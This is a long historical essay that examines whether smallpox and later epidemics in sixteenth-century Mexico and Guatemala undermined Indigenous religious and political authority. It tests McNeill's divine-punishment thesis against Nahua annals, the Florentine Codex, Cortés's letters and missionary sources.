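# How epidemics after European contact undermined religious and political authority in the Americas

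## The claim that epidemics destroyed authority as well as lives

In the first century after Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492, some Indigenous populations of the Americas shrank by as much as 95 percent. Smallpox, measles and other diseases that crossed the Atlantic with Europeans and Africans caused most of the deaths, alongside war, forced labour and hunger. Nobody knows how many people died in total. The historian David S. Jones reviewed the literature and found estimates ranging from 8 million to 112 million for the hemisphere's population before the collapse, and from 7 million to 100 million for the dead. In this report, a contact epidemic means an outbreak among an Indigenous population of a disease that arrived or spread through contact with Europeans.

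Many historians think these epidemics also damaged the legitimacy of rulers, priests and healers. They argue that when people kept dying whatever these leaders did, the leaders lost the trust that had let them organise a defence. Legitimacy is the belief of the governed that a ruler, priest or institution has a right to their obedience. A ruler who loses it needs guards to enforce orders that people once followed willingly.

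If epidemics destroyed authority as well as lives, that would help explain how a few hundred Spaniards came to govern millions of people and why so many of those people accepted baptism. But the conquerors also liked to believe that God had fought for them, and a historian who attributes the same belief to the conquered without good evidence may only be repeating the conquerors' account.

### The argument from divine punishment

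The best-known version of this claim appears in William H. McNeill's *Plagues and Peoples* (1976), a history of the world told through infectious disease. McNeill makes the argument in barely three pages (215 to 217 in the Anchor edition), starting from the puzzle of how tiny Spanish forces won so quickly.

McNeill argued that both the Spaniards and Indigenous Americans saw epidemic disease as divine punishment. The Spaniards drew this belief from the Old Testament and Christian tradition. Indigenous Americans believed in gods who were often angry with human beings, and they had never experienced anything like these epidemics, so they naturally attributed them to a supernatural cause. Missionaries urged the same interpretation on their converts.

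The disease largely spared the Spaniards, because most of them had caught smallpox as children and survivors do not usually catch it again. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, the historian Robert McCaa (1994) mentions a Spanish writer of the period who found it remarkable that a man he knew had reached twenty without catching it. Smallpox therefore killed a much larger share of Indigenous people than of the Spaniards living beside them, a pattern called selective mortality.

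McNeill thought that because people saw pestilence as divine judgment and it struck only the native side, it seemed to everybody that both the Aztec gods and the Christian one approved of the Spanish. He wrote, "Native authority structures crumbled; the old gods seemed to have abdicated." Mass conversion followed, as did obedience to priests, viceroys, landowners and tax collectors. He even called the ease of the Spanish conquests "unintelligible on any other basis".

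That last step is too strong, because other bases exist. Douglas A. Daniel, for example, credits Spanish infantry tactics and cavalry with a critical part in the victory over the Aztecs. McNeill's reasoning about belief also has a gap, because in the text of those three pages he quotes no Indigenous person who drew the conclusion he describes. He infers what people must have thought from what they had seen. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted in September 1976 that the book rested on secondary sources and that its author was weakest "in the field of ideas", where he tended to treat religion and politics as biological adjustments. Yet the same reviewer repeated the claim about the "total demoralization" of the Indians without questioning it.

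Critics have also questioned the medical premise, but their objections weaken the claim less. Jones argues that the phrase "no immunity" conflates genes, childhood exposure, and the effects of hunger and exhaustion, and that nobody's immune system is simply defenceless. He is probably right, but what matters for legitimacy is that onlookers in 1520 could see one group dying and another not, whatever the reason.

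The plague that struck Athens in 430 BC is a better test of McNeill's argument. Thucydides, who caught it and recovered, wrote that it killed people in the city indiscriminately. People gave up on temples and oracles and concluded that worshipping the gods made no difference. No rival god benefited, which fits McNeill's account, since he held that authority can pass only to people who are spared. But Thucydides also recorded that the plague hardly touched the Peloponnese, the home of Athens's enemies, and that Athenians recalled an oracle in which the god had promised to take the Spartan side. Some thought the promise was coming true. Athens therefore had both an apparent divine verdict and an unharmed enemy, the two premises of McNeill's argument. It wavered and asked for peace terms but did not surrender until 404 BC, so submission was evidently not "the only possible response", as McNeill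 called it in the American case.

### Three effects of one epidemic

The phrase "the epidemic broke their resistance" can describe quite different events. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 250 can fight, and the wall takes 120 to hold. An epidemic kills 300 inhabitants. A month later a hostile army arrives, and the town opens its gates.

Direct losses, meaning the deaths, illness and hunger that an epidemic itself causes, may explain it. If 75 of the dead were fighters, and 100 of the remaining 175 can barely stand or are the only people left to fetch water for a sick household, that leaves 75 to defend a wall that needs 120. This could happen even if everyone in the town still revered its ruler and its gods. Hunger makes the losses worse. The Franciscan friar Toribio de Motolinía, in a passage that McCaa translates, described people in Mexico who all fell ill at once, so that nobody could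 nurse the others or make bread.

Or suppose that all 175 are fit, but the dead include the ruler, his heir, most of the council and the one old woman who knew the ceremony with which the town goes to war. Two cousins claim the ruler's seat, and each forbids his followers to obey the other. The town has suffered a loss of office-holders: the death of rulers, elders and ritual specialists (people whose recognised work is healing, divination or ceremony), together with the loss of what only they knew or could decide. McNeill's own account of Peru fits this explanation far better than it fits his theory, because nothing in the account requires anyone to doubt a god. The Inca ruler died in the epidemic, his chosen heir died too, civil war followed, and Francisco Pizarro's Spaniards arrived in a country already badly damaged.

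The remaining version is the only one in which the ruler loses legitimacy. He and his council are alive, and 175 fighters are well enough to fight. But he had paid for public rites against the sickness, everyone had seen them fail, and none of the strangers camped outside had died. When he calls for defenders, forty people come.

From outside the wall the three look identical. Telling them apart takes evidence of other kinds:

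| Effect | What it should leave in the record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct losses | Towns with more deaths fight less, whatever they believe; resistance returns as the sick recover | Towns with few deaths give up as well |
| Loss of office-holders | Empty seats, disputed successions, lapsed ceremonies; obedience returns when a successor takes office | People ignore living rulers whose position nobody disputes |
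| Loss of legitimacy | People mock, desert or attack living leaders and give a reason; the refusal outlasts the epidemic | People go on fighting under the old leaders, or compete to fill the old posts |

In real epidemics these effects occur together and can worsen one another. A teenager who inherits a dead uncle's office, for example, may lack the uncle's standing. Weakened authority can also lead to more deaths, because somebody has to organise nursing, food and water. McCaa cites a smallpox outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99. By his figures, 24 of the 421 infected people who accepted care died (6 percent), compared with 163 (74 percent) in a settlement half as large that declined it. The two communities surely differed in other ways, so nursing may not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large means a high death toll could be partly a result of broken trust as well as a cause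 of it.

### Why doubt can spread faster than disease

Even a ruler whom most people still trust can lose a town. Defending a wall is worth the risk only if enough others turn up, so each person has to guess what the others will do. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" (also called a Schelling point) for the option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Obedience works partly this way. When the ruler beats the drum, people come because they expect the others to come, and they expect this because the others always have.

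If only 20 of the 175 fit survivors have privately lost faith, the other 155 are still more than enough to defend a wall that needs 120. But nobody can know how many others have lost faith. If each of the 155 guesses that 60 people have, each expects only 115 defenders, which is too few. Staying at home with the children then becomes the sensible choice, even for someone whose own trust has not changed. The wall goes undefended although the town had enough loyal people to hold it.

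Doubt about a ruler can spread faster than smallpox. The disease passes from person to person, and the first symptoms appear about two weeks after infection. By McCaa's account, it took from May to September 1520 to travel some 150 miles inland from the coast of Mexico. But if a ruler leads a procession through a town to stop the epidemic and the deaths continue, everyone learns of the failure in the same week and knows that the others have too. A messenger can carry the story to the next valley before anyone there has a fever.

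McNeill held that the outbreak in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, looked like divine punishment for attacking the Spaniards, and that the peoples around the lake therefore joined the Spanish commander, Hernán Cortés, and cut off the city's food. They may have reasoned this way, but a lakeside town could also have changed sides simply because it expected its neighbours to do so. Smallpox also struck Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies, as McNeill himself noted, which makes the disease harder to interpret as punishment for attacking the Spaniards.

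No surveys from the sixteenth century exist to test this model. If it is right, people could have stopped obeying without deciding that the Christian God was stronger, as long as they suspected that their neighbours had. Obedience could also have returned as suddenly as it went, if a new leader changed what people expected of one another.

### Who wrote the evidence, and why

Very few Indigenous people who lived through these epidemics left contemporary records of what they thought of their leaders. Historians work from four kinds of evidence, each biased in its own way.

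Texts in Indigenous languages come closest to direct testimony. The most famous is the Florentine Codex, which Nahua scholars compiled in Nahuatl under the direction of the Franciscan Bernardino de Sahagún. Most such texts were written decades after the events, by people who had learned the alphabet from friars, knew the outcome and had to consider Christian readers. Any stories of omens and departing gods in them could easily reflect hindsight. Most of the older records that might have been used to check these accounts are missing. McCaa notes that Christian authorities destroyed many in their campaigns against the old religion.

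The year-by-year annals are briefer and, for some purposes, more useful. The Annals of Tlatelolco devote about 4,000 words to the conquest and two lines to the epidemic. The Annals of Tecamachalco, from a district southeast of Puebla, record a "very frightful" smallpox for 1520 and omit the conquest. The entries that McCaa quotes name dead lords and sometimes their successors, but none attributes the disease to a god. Annals did not deal with theology, so this omission proves little. They are good evidence that office-holders died, but weak evidence that authority lost legitimacy.

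Missionary letters are the richest source, but they also require the most caution. Jesuits in New Spain, the Spanish colony centred on Mexico, wrote thousands of letters and reports in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The anthropologist Daniel Reff explains in *Plagues, Priests and Demons* that they wrote for novices, superiors, and royal and church officials. By 1645 fewer than half of all Jesuits were missionaries, since most had come to prefer teaching, and the missions depended on the order for men and money and on the Spanish Crown for funds and permission. Letters describing how God struck down idolaters and cured the baptised were therefore partly a way to argue for more men and money.

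The letters also borrowed scenes from early Christian lives of the saints. Miraculous cures, perhaps the most common stock episode in those lives, appear throughout Jesuit writing from Mexico. Andrés Pérez de Ribas, whose history of the missions appeared in 1645, described two colleagues who died under a hail of arrows as "two Saint Sebastians". So when a missionary reports that a native healer failed, a baptised child recovered and the village then asked for baptism, he may be describing what he saw or repeating a story much like one he read in the seminary. Reff, who follows McNeill in linking conversion to epidemics, does not reject the letters. He thinks the old scenes appealed to the Jesuits partly because their situation resembled that of missionaries in late Roman Europe. That is plausible, but readers still have to judge each scene separately.

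An editor could also add divine punishment to an account after its author had finished it. Motolinía's *Memoriales* survive alongside a *Historia* long thought to be his own work. McCaa, building on the Mexican scholar Edmundo O'Gorman, treats the *Historia* as a mangled abridgement by someone else, probably made in Spain. The abridger changed Motolinía's statement that half the people died in some provinces to say that more than half died in most. He also inserted a phrase about God punishing the land and its people, and cut a passage in which the friar attributed most of Mexico's plagues to "the cruelty and depravity of men", with God merely permitting them. When McCaa was writing, only the *Historia* had been translated into English.

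A missionary's testimony deserves more weight when it goes against his own interest. Jones quotes the Jesuit Jérôme Lalemant, who observed, though no superior wanted to read it, that the places where his colleagues "were most welcome, where we baptized most people" were also the places where most people died.

Conquerors wrote to advance their own interests. McCaa calls Cortés's letters to the emperor Charles V briefs for his own cause, and smallpox fills about half a page out of some 250. Cortés mentioned it because it helped him explain why he had taken over a royal power: chiefs were dying, he wrote, and their people wanted him to appoint the successors. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, claiming compensation from the Crown in the early 1540s for his part in the siege of Tenochtitlan, reported that disease had killed more than a quarter of the population, including many captains, and that "miraculously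 Our Lord killed them". Both men's accounts are decent evidence that leaders died, but close to worthless as evidence of what the survivors believed. English colonists made similar claims; John Smith thought that God had provided the country for his nation by destroying the natives with plague.

Archaeological evidence avoids the bias of writers who had patrons to please. Excavators can find deserted houses, hasty burials, and shrines that people abandoned or kept in repair. But smallpox usually kills or passes too quickly to mark the bones, and excavators can seldom date a layer to a single year. Nor can they tell from a deserted shrine whether its worshippers died, moved away or stopped believing. Archaeology has helped only modestly even with population estimates. According to Jones, archaeologists and specialists in ancient disease have narrowed the population of North America before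 contact only to between 2 and 12 million.

### Four questions for each case

With evidence like this, a general impression of collapse is unreliable, but four narrower questions can at least distinguish one epidemic from another. The first is whom people blamed. McNeill's argument holds only if they blamed their own sins, gods or leaders. If they blamed the foreigners for sorcery or poison, the same death toll gave them a reason to fight. According to Thucydides, Athenians in the port of Piraeus also at first supposed that the enemy had poisoned the cisterns.

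Selective mortality could persuade people only if they could see both those who died and those who were spared. Reff found considerable evidence that epidemics moved north through Mexico ahead of the missions, and in McNeill's own chronology smallpox reached the Inca lands in 1525 or 1526, years before Pizarro's conquest. People in such places had no healthy Spaniards to compare with the dying. A local healer's reputation might still have suffered, but people had no foreign god to turn to instead.

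It also matters who gained authority, because missionaries and conquerors were not the only people who could. When a ruler was discredited, a rival healer or an ambitious cousin might benefit, as might a prophet leading a revitalization movement. The anthropologist Anthony Wallace used that term for an organised attempt by members of a society to build a more satisfying culture, often in a time of crisis. Conversion here means acceptance of baptism or Christian practice. It is a poor measure of who gained authority, because people could accept either for protection, for food or because their neighbours had, without giving up any earlier belief.

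The last question is whether resistance fell, and when. If a town made terms before anyone fell ill, its surrender is not evidence of the effects of disease. If it surrendered at the height of the sickness and rebelled two years later, the surrender seems to have resulted from direct losses. To show that leaders had lost legitimacy, historians need rarer evidence of people who had recovered their strength and had living leaders to follow, but still would not fight for them.

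## Central Mexico, 1520–1521: what the Nahua accounts say about smallpox

Smallpox reached Mexico in the spring of 1520, in the middle of a war. Cortés had been in Tenochtitlan since November 1519, first as a guest of its ruler, Moctezuma, and then as his jailer. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Mexica, the people of the city and the leading power in the Aztec empire, drove Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men. Moctezuma was dead by then. Cortés took refuge with his allies in Tlaxcala, an independent state to the east, and then made war on the nearby province of Tepeaca. He was still there when smallpox entered Tenochtitlan in September or October. At the end of December he marched from Tlaxcala back toward the city, which he took in August 1521. The Mexica and the Tlaxcalans were enemies, but both were Nahuas, historians' name for the Nahuatl-speaking peoples of central Mexico.

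This epidemic was McNeill's main example of disease as divine punishment, and the idea still appears in reference works. According to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, many Indigenous people saw the deaths as a sign of divine favour towards the invaders. The longest Nahuatl description of the epidemic, chapter 29 of Book XII of the Florentine Codex, is the obvious place to check whether Nahuas thought so at the time.

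### An epidemic without a god

The historian James Lockhart translated both the Nahuatl and Spanish columns of the manuscript in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 29*. The Nahuatl probably dates from about 1555, and Sahagún had added a freer Spanish version by 1586. Sahagún wrote that his helpers were prominent elders who had lived through the war.

The Nahua accounts call the disease "the great rash" and also a cocoliztli, the general Nahuatl word for sickness. Historians use the same word for the great Mexican epidemics of 1545 and 1576. Pustules covered people's faces, heads and chests. The sick lay in their houses, unable to turn over or raise their heads, and cried out when they moved. Many starved because nobody was looking after anyone else. In the Spanish column, Sahagún specifies that nobody was able to prepare food. The disease lasted sixty days and then moved towards Chalco, in the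 southeast of the lake basin.

The Nahua writers also described milder cases, in which people had only scattered pustules, suffered little and mostly survived. They added that many of those crippled by the disease later recovered. Their account of the disease ends with the Spaniards arriving while the Mexica warriors were "greatly weakened" by it.

In the most famous Nahua account of the epidemic, the writers name no god, though one of the months they use for dating, Teotl eco, has the Nahuatl word for a god in its name. They accuse nobody of a sin and mention no priest or healer. The only sacred building in the chapter is a church of San Miguel, which Sahagún mentions in the Spanish text to show where a skirmish took place. The writers don't blame the Spaniards for bringing the disease or say whom people blamed.

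The chapter's silence about a divine cause means more because the Nahuas did have an idea of a god who sends plague. Book VI of the same codex opens with a long prayer to the god Tezcatlipoca for use in time of pestilence. *Aztec Kings Had Rules for Plagues, Including “Do Not Be a Fool”* (The Saturday Evening Post, 2020) raises the question of how often people repeated a prayer like this as smallpox spread through Mexico. They may well have done so, and elders working for a friar had good reason not to dwell on it. But the same elders could easily have pleased him by writing that the Christian God had punished the idolaters. They did not, and Sahagún did not add it when he translated the chapter.

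He did bring God into a later history of the conquest, finished in 1585, which he wrote because he found the Nahua version too hostile to the Spaniards. In the passage that McCaa translates from it, the Spaniards see God's hand in the epidemic and take courage from the havoc it was causing among the Mexica, "firmly believing that God was on their side". McNeill described the Mexica as sharing this belief, but the passage does not say that they did.

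### The diviners who failed in 1519

Ritual specialists fail more than once in Book XII, but against the Spaniards and before anyone in the city had smallpox. In chapter 8 of Lockhart's translation, Moctezuma sends sorcerers to the coast to cast spells to make the strangers "take sick, die, or turn back". The spells have no effect, and the sorcerers return and tell him that they are no match for such people.

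In chapter 13, also in Lockhart's translation, a second party of sorcerers and priests sets out and meets a man on the road who looks drunk. He is dressed like someone from Chalco and has eight grass ropes tied round his chest. He shouts at them that Moctezuma has done wrong and destroyed people, and that Mexico is gone for good. They look back and see every temple and house in the city burning. When the man vanishes, they decide that he was Tezcatlipoca. Moctezuma hears their report, hangs his head for a long time and says that he and his people are resigned to whatever they will see.

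This scene comes closer than anything in chapter 29 to McNeill's picture of gods who had abdicated, but the Nahuatl and Spanish columns differ on that point. In the Nahuatl the stranger says that Mexico no longer exists, while in the Spanish he says that he will never again take notice of Mexico, look after it or defend it. Only Sahagún's Spanish, then, has a god explicitly deciding to desert his people. Sahagún may have understood the Nahuatl better than modern readers do, as Lockhart allows for another line of the same speech, and his Nahua assistants could have explained it to him. Still, a historian who quotes the scene as a Nahua admission that the gods had left should say which column the words come from.

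There is also good reason to doubt that anyone told such stories in 1519. Book XII opens with eight omens, the first appearing ten years before the Spaniards came. In Lockhart's translation of chapter 1, a tongue of flame hangs in the night sky for a year, a temple catches fire by itself and the lake boils without wind. A woman walks at night crying that her children are about to go forever. Hunters bring Moctezuma a bird with a mirror in its head. In the mirror he sees men dressed for war and riding on deer, which his soothsayers cannot explain.

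These omens match later events suspiciously well, and they show signs of the period when they were written down. In the Nahuatl text, the burning temple belongs to "diablo" Huitzilopochtli. Nobody in the city would have used the Spanish word for devil for the chief god of the Mexica in 1510. A burning temple was also the usual sign for a conquered town in Mesoamerican picture writing. Ancient Pages' *Did The 8 Omens Of The Aztecs Foretell The End* quotes a suggestion that a native historian devised the temple omens after the conquest to further illustrate the empire's fall. Nahua histories also include omens of the earlier fall of the city of Tollan. Roman histories include omens of great battles, and Nahua students at the friars' college in Tlatelolco learned Latin.

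The story that Moctezuma took the Spaniards for gods, which also appears in chapter 8, has a similar problem. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) traces one of its first appearances in print to a 1552 book by Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, who had never been to the Americas.

Some of the omens may still have been real events that people remembered and interpreted only after the defeat. Comets do appear, thatched temples do burn, and Nahuas did consult diviners about such things. Either way, the omens are evidence of how Nahuas explained the conquest a generation later. Moctezuma was also a convenient person to blame. Sahagún did much of the work in Tlatelolco, a neighbouring city that Tenochtitlan had conquered in 1473, and its elders had no particular reason to be kind to Moctezuma.

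The article *As if His Heart Died* argues that historians have misread Moctezuma's apparent cowardice, because the descriptions of pain and fright in Book XII draw on old Mesoamerican ideas of illness. It reconstructs those ideas from colonial sources and modern ethnography. Chapter 13 does contain such language. The diviners' hearts fail them, they fall silent as though someone had forced something down their throats, and Moctezuma sits "like someone on the verge of death".

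If that reading is right, the elders who recalled 1519 in the 1550s described it partly in terms of the sickness that followed, and the ruler's paralysis is poor evidence that he had lost faith in his gods. I find this persuasive for the bodily details but less so for the angry speech on the road, because there a god accuses the ruler of destroying his people, which is a political charge. Chapter 13 therefore contains an attack on a ruler's legitimacy, but it concerns how he governed and has no connection with smallpox.

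### Dead rulers and new ones

The political effects of the epidemic are much easier to document, because they consist of dead people with names and quarrels over their seats.

The most important person to die of smallpox was Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's brother and successor, who had led the expulsion of the Spaniards. The historian Francis Brooks, as part of a larger argument that the outbreak of 1520 was no worse than smallpox in Europe, wrongly claimed that no source gave smallpox as the cause of Cuitláhuac's death. McCaa found several that do. The Annals of Tenochtitlan record that Cuitláhuac ruled for only eighty days and died of the pustules. McCaa dates his death to late November or early December. A picture in the same annals shows his wrapped corpse with small globes around it, which one historian identified as the sign for smallpox. Peter Martyr, writing in Spain before 1526, also gives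 smallpox as the cause.

Smallpox killed rulers with decades of experience. Chimalpahin, the Nahua historian of Chalco, lists among those who died of it in 1520 a lord who had ruled for thirty-three years, that lord's adviser, a noblewoman, and another lord who had governed for thirty-five years, along with his son. At Cuauhtitlan, northwest of the lakes, a newly installed ruler and another lord of the town died of the same disease.

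The successors were weaker, at least at first. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier of Cortés who wrote his account in the 1560s, describes the new Mexica ruler, Cuauhtémoc, as a brave man of about twenty-five whose people trembled before him. But in the extracts in Virginia Tech's *Smallpox in Mexico*, Cuauhtémoc sends garrisons to keep the Spaniards out, and he gives some local rulers gold jewels and excuses others from tribute because he fears they will join Cortés. McCaa offers a good explanation. A new Mexica ruler normally established his authority by going to war against subject towns, but Cuauhtémoc had no time to do this because Cortés was back within weeks and began to win over the same towns, often by negotiation.

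The clearest political consequence of the epidemic was that Cortés appointed new rulers in those towns. He described this to Charles V in his third letter, dated May 1522, which Francis MacNutt translated in *Letters of Cortes* (1908). In mid-December 1520 he stopped at Cholula at its people's request. Many of their caciques, as the Spaniards called local rulers, had died of smallpox, and they wanted him to appoint new ones with their approval. He did so in two or three days. He then told them he was about to make war on Tenochtitlan and asked for men, and they promised to help.

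In Tlaxcala, Cortés learned that smallpox had killed Maxixcatzin, the lord who had argued hardest for the Spanish alliance after the defeat in June. By Cortés's account, the chiefs asked him to recognise Maxixcatzin's son, a boy of twelve or thirteen, as heir. Díaz instead remembered disputes over the succession, which Cortés settled by decree in favour of a legitimate son.

The third case was Chalco. Two sons of its dead lord came to Texcoco, where Cortés had made his base, to offer their allegiance. Cortés gives no cause for the father's death, but Díaz says it was smallpox. Díaz adds that Cortés divided the inheritance, giving the elder brother Chalco and more than half of the subject towns, and the younger Tlamanalco and the rest. Chalco, which had been subject to Tenochtitlan under a lord of its own, now had two young lords who owed their shares to Cortés.

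These reports are not fully reliable. Cortés had to defend his use of a royal power and had every reason to make the requests sound spontaneous. Díaz has each of the two dying lords tell his heirs to obey the Spaniards because they were destined to rule the country. With two such speeches so close together, Díaz seems more likely to be repeating a Spanish theme than reporting two conversations. In Cortés's much earlier letter, the lord of Chalco regrets only that he will die without having met Cortés. The basic facts are more reliable, since the two men disagree about details and the Nahua annals confirm several of the deaths.

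A fourth succession, in Texcoco, shows that Cortés could decide who ruled even without smallpox. Before the epidemic, while he held Moctezuma prisoner, he installed a lord there with Moctezuma's approval. That lord's brother Coanacoch later had him killed, on orders from Tenochtitlan, and ruled in his place. When the Spaniards reached Texcoco at the end of December 1520, Coanacoch fled across the lake with many of his people. Cortés then had the few who remained accept another brother, a boy who had become a Christian and taken the name Don Fernando.

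Even without smallpox, a powerful outsider could install his candidate wherever a ruling family was divided, and Moctezuma's approval suggests that people already expected an overlord to have a say in the choice of ruler. The epidemic left many offices vacant at once, just when the overlord in Tenochtitlan was himself newly installed. This is the loss of office-holders described in the previous section, since the people of Cholula still wanted caciques and went to some trouble to get them.

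### Whether the Mexica lost the will to fight

The Spaniards entered Texcoco without a battle in early 1521, when any break that smallpox had caused between the Mexica and their rulers should have been visible. Díaz attributes the lack of resistance partly to illness, because many warriors were still recovering and were too weak to fight. McCaa quotes this explanation because abridged English editions tend to leave it out. The loss of fighting strength was a direct effect of the disease and should have passed as people recovered, so the lack of resistance may not show that the bond had broken.

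It seems to have passed quickly. About a week later Cortés attacked Iztapalapa, the town Cuitláhuac had ruled before he ruled the Mexica. Its people had lost their most famous lord to smallpox only weeks earlier, yet they fought the Spaniards on land and from canoes, withdrew to the houses built over the water, and opened a dyke so that the lake would cut off the attackers' retreat. Cortés claimed that more than six thousand of them died. He admitted that if he had stayed three more hours, none of his force would have escaped.

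Cortés also tried persuasion. He sent word to Tenochtitlan that the principal people responsible for the earlier war were already dead, and that he wanted to put the past behind them and be friends. The offer was shrewd because it let the new leaders make peace without admitting any fault, but they did not accept it.

The second half of chapter 29 describes resistance. Right after the account of the disease, Mexica warriors chase the Spaniards out of Nonoalco, at the edge of Tlatelolco, while others shoot at them from war boats. The siege lasted almost three months. *Cortes begs Mexicas to surrender* (Fitch 2004) reproduces a passage from the siege's final days, in which Cortés is still arranging for heavy guns and lake ships to attack the small part of the city that remained. The Mexica were starving and their ruler had been in power for less than a year, but they kept fighting under him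 from house to house, which shows that they had not withdrawn their obedience.

Many of the subject towns did change sides, but Cortés reports that their envoys gave him worldly reasons that winter. The people of Otumba said that the Mexica had forced them to fight. Those of Chalco said they had wanted to come earlier but had not dared, because of a Mexica garrison nearby. Tenochtitlan sent messengers to the lords of Coatlinchan and Huexotla, threatening them with its numbers and offering them better towns if they would move to the capital. The two lords tied the messengers up and handed them to Cortés. Some weeks later, very frightened, they asked him whether to hide their wives and children in the hills. People in that position were guessing who would win and what their neighbours would do.

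In Cortés's account, none of these envoys described smallpox as a judgment on the Mexica or their gods. If a town had told him that its gods had sent the sickness because it had opposed him, he would surely have put it in the letter, since in the same pages he tells the emperor that God seemed to have reminded him of the broken dyke at Iztapalapa just in time.

McCaa also points out that no Spaniards were alive in Tenochtitlan during the epidemic, so the Mexica there could not compare themselves with healthy Spaniards. People to the east, around Tepeaca, where Cortés's army spent the autumn, could make that comparison, as could his Tlaxcalan allies.

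If people turned to the Christian God because smallpox killed them and spared the Spaniards, the Spaniards' allies should have been the first to do so. There is a hint of this in Díaz, who reports that the aged lord Xicotencatl willingly accepted baptism in December, just after Maxixcatzin died. But Díaz gives no reason connected with smallpox, and Xicotencatl had been an ally of the Spaniards for more than a year.

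Tlaxcala stayed in the war despite the epidemic. Early in 1521 its people carried the timbers for thirteen small warships about eighteen leagues over the mountains to Texcoco, so that Cortés could attack Tenochtitlan from the lake. He counted eight thousand carriers and more than twenty thousand warriors to guard them. The round numbers are probably inflated, but he also says the column took six hours to enter Texcoco. A Tlaxcalan commander, Chichimecatecle, was so offended at losing his place in the vanguard that the Spaniards had trouble calming him down.

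Smallpox struck both sides of the war, and both kept fighting. Tlaxcala had lost the man whom Cortés called its principal lord, and a child had inherited his seat. But it still had other lords, and it badly wanted to defeat an old enemy. In *The 1522 Collective*, Townsend observes that people still had to feed their children after a catastrophe and that existing rivalries did not necessarily fade.

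### What the priests said about their gods

The best-known statement of religious defeat from central Mexico comes from a different text, Sahagún's *Coloquios*, a dialogue in Nahuatl and Spanish. It presents the talks that the first twelve Franciscan missionaries held in 1524 with the surviving Mexica lords and priests. Sahagún did not reach Mexico until 1529, and he composed the text in 1564 from older papers, with the help of Nahua scholars and elders. Historians disagree about whether it preserves one real debate or condenses years of conversations into a single scene.

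The friars tell the priests that their gods are false. The priests answer, in effect, that they may as well die, since their gods are already dead. This line comes near the start of a long reply in which the priests refuse to give the gods up, though taken alone it seems to be just the evidence McNeill needed. The priests say that their ancestors never taught that these gods were untrue, and that the gods gave them rain and maize and gave their forefathers the right to rule. They warn that the common people may rise up if suddenly told to abandon their gods. They say it is enough that they have already lost the power to govern. They will not accept the new teaching as true, and they say the friars may do with them as they please.

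The priests are talking about a military and political defeat. They do not mention smallpox, although every adult in the room would have lived through the epidemic. Their warning about the common people also implies that ordinary worshippers had not deserted the gods, or at least that the priests could plausibly claim this three years after the conquest.

Sahagún, a friar, wrote the dialogue forty years later, so it is not conclusive evidence of what anyone believed in 1524. He was describing the start of a successful conversion, and portraying the priests as worthy opponents made for a better story. Yet as a missionary he could easily have had them confess that the sickness had discredited their gods, and he instead had them refuse to give up their gods.

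### The Kaqchikel rulers

Farther south, in highland Guatemala, smallpox or a similar disease killed rulers of the Kaqchikel Maya before they had seen a Spaniard. According to Virginia Tech's *Mayan Experience With Smallpox*, several Indigenous authors wrote the Kaqchikel annals piece by piece at the end of the sixteenth century. The entries for 1520 and 1521 describe a sickness that began with coughs and nosebleeds. So many people died that dogs and vultures ate the bodies, and half of the survivors fled to the fields. Both Kaqchikel kings, Hunyg and Lahuh Noh, died, as did Hunyg's eldest son. The annalist writes that he and the other young people became orphans, but he does not say that a god was angry or that a priest had failed.

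The Kaqchikel, too, replaced their dead kings, choosing Cahi Imox and Belehe Qat about a hundred days after the deaths. In April 1524 the new kings received the Spaniards as friends and helped them against rival Maya kingdoms. Within months the Spanish commander, Pedro de Alvarado, was demanding more gold than they could deliver. Led by the same two kings, the Kaqchikel left their capital and began a war against him that lasted until 1530.

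## Central Mexico, 1576–1581: an epidemic that shook the colonial church

By the time the next great epidemics struck central Mexico, Catholic priests were leading the prayers against disease. Friars had been baptising Nahuas and their neighbours since the 1520s, and the region was now the centre of New Spain. If a religion loses authority when its rites fail to stop people dying, the epidemic of 1576 should have weakened the Christian clergy just as smallpox supposedly weakened the Mexica priests in 1520.

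In *The church of the dead* (2021), the historian Jennifer Scheper Hughes argues that the church was in ruins after the epidemic and that Spanish missionaries despaired of its future in Mexico, but that the surviving Indigenous towns rebuilt it on their own terms. McNeill's theory would not predict this outcome.

### Two great sicknesses without a certain cause

Nahuas called both the epidemic of 1545 and that of 1576 huey cocoliztli, "great sickness". Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, estimate that the first killed between 5 and 15 million people, up to 80 percent of the native population. The wide range mostly reflects how little is known about the population before the epidemic. For 1576 to 1578 they estimate 2 to 2.5 million deaths, about half of the remaining population, while Hughes gives almost two million. Smith-Christopher,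 in a review of Hughes's *The Church of the Dead*, gives more than 12 million for 1576 to 1581. That can hardly be right, since Acuna-Soto and colleagues' figures imply that fewer than half that many people were alive at the time.

Francisco Hernández, a former physician to Philip II and the chief medical officer of New Spain, treated the sick in 1576. Malvido and Viesca reproduce his account in *La epidemia de cocoliztli de 1576*. The sick burned with fever and had a terrible thirst. Their tongues turned black, their eyes and skin yellow, and their urine green or black. Many became delirious, hard lumps grew behind their ears, and blood ran from their noses. They often died within three or four days. In Tlatelolco, Sahagún counted ten deaths a day, then twenty, then as many as eighty. The disease eased in 1577 but returned in 1579, and Hughes treats the years up to 1581 as one epidemic that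 came in surges.

Nobody knows what the disease was. Malvido and Viesca considered epidemic hepatitis and several illnesses linked to famine before settling on plague. Acuna-Soto and colleagues prefer a haemorrhagic fever, caused by a virus native to Mexico and carried by rodents. Tree rings from Durango, in the north, show that both epidemics fell within the worst drought there in 600 years. Acuna-Soto's team suggests that in a drought, rodents crowd around the remaining food and water and infect one another. When conditions improve, the animals spread into fields and houses, where people breathe in particles of their droppings. Indigenous labourers worked those fields, which would explain why they suffered most.

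The geographic evidence for Acuna-Soto and colleagues' theory is weak. They argue that a disease from across the Atlantic should have struck the coasts as well as the highlands, whereas cocoliztli largely spared the hot lowlands. But Malvido and Viesca point out that Hernández, the theory's best medical witness, wrote that the disease was only somewhat milder in the warm country.

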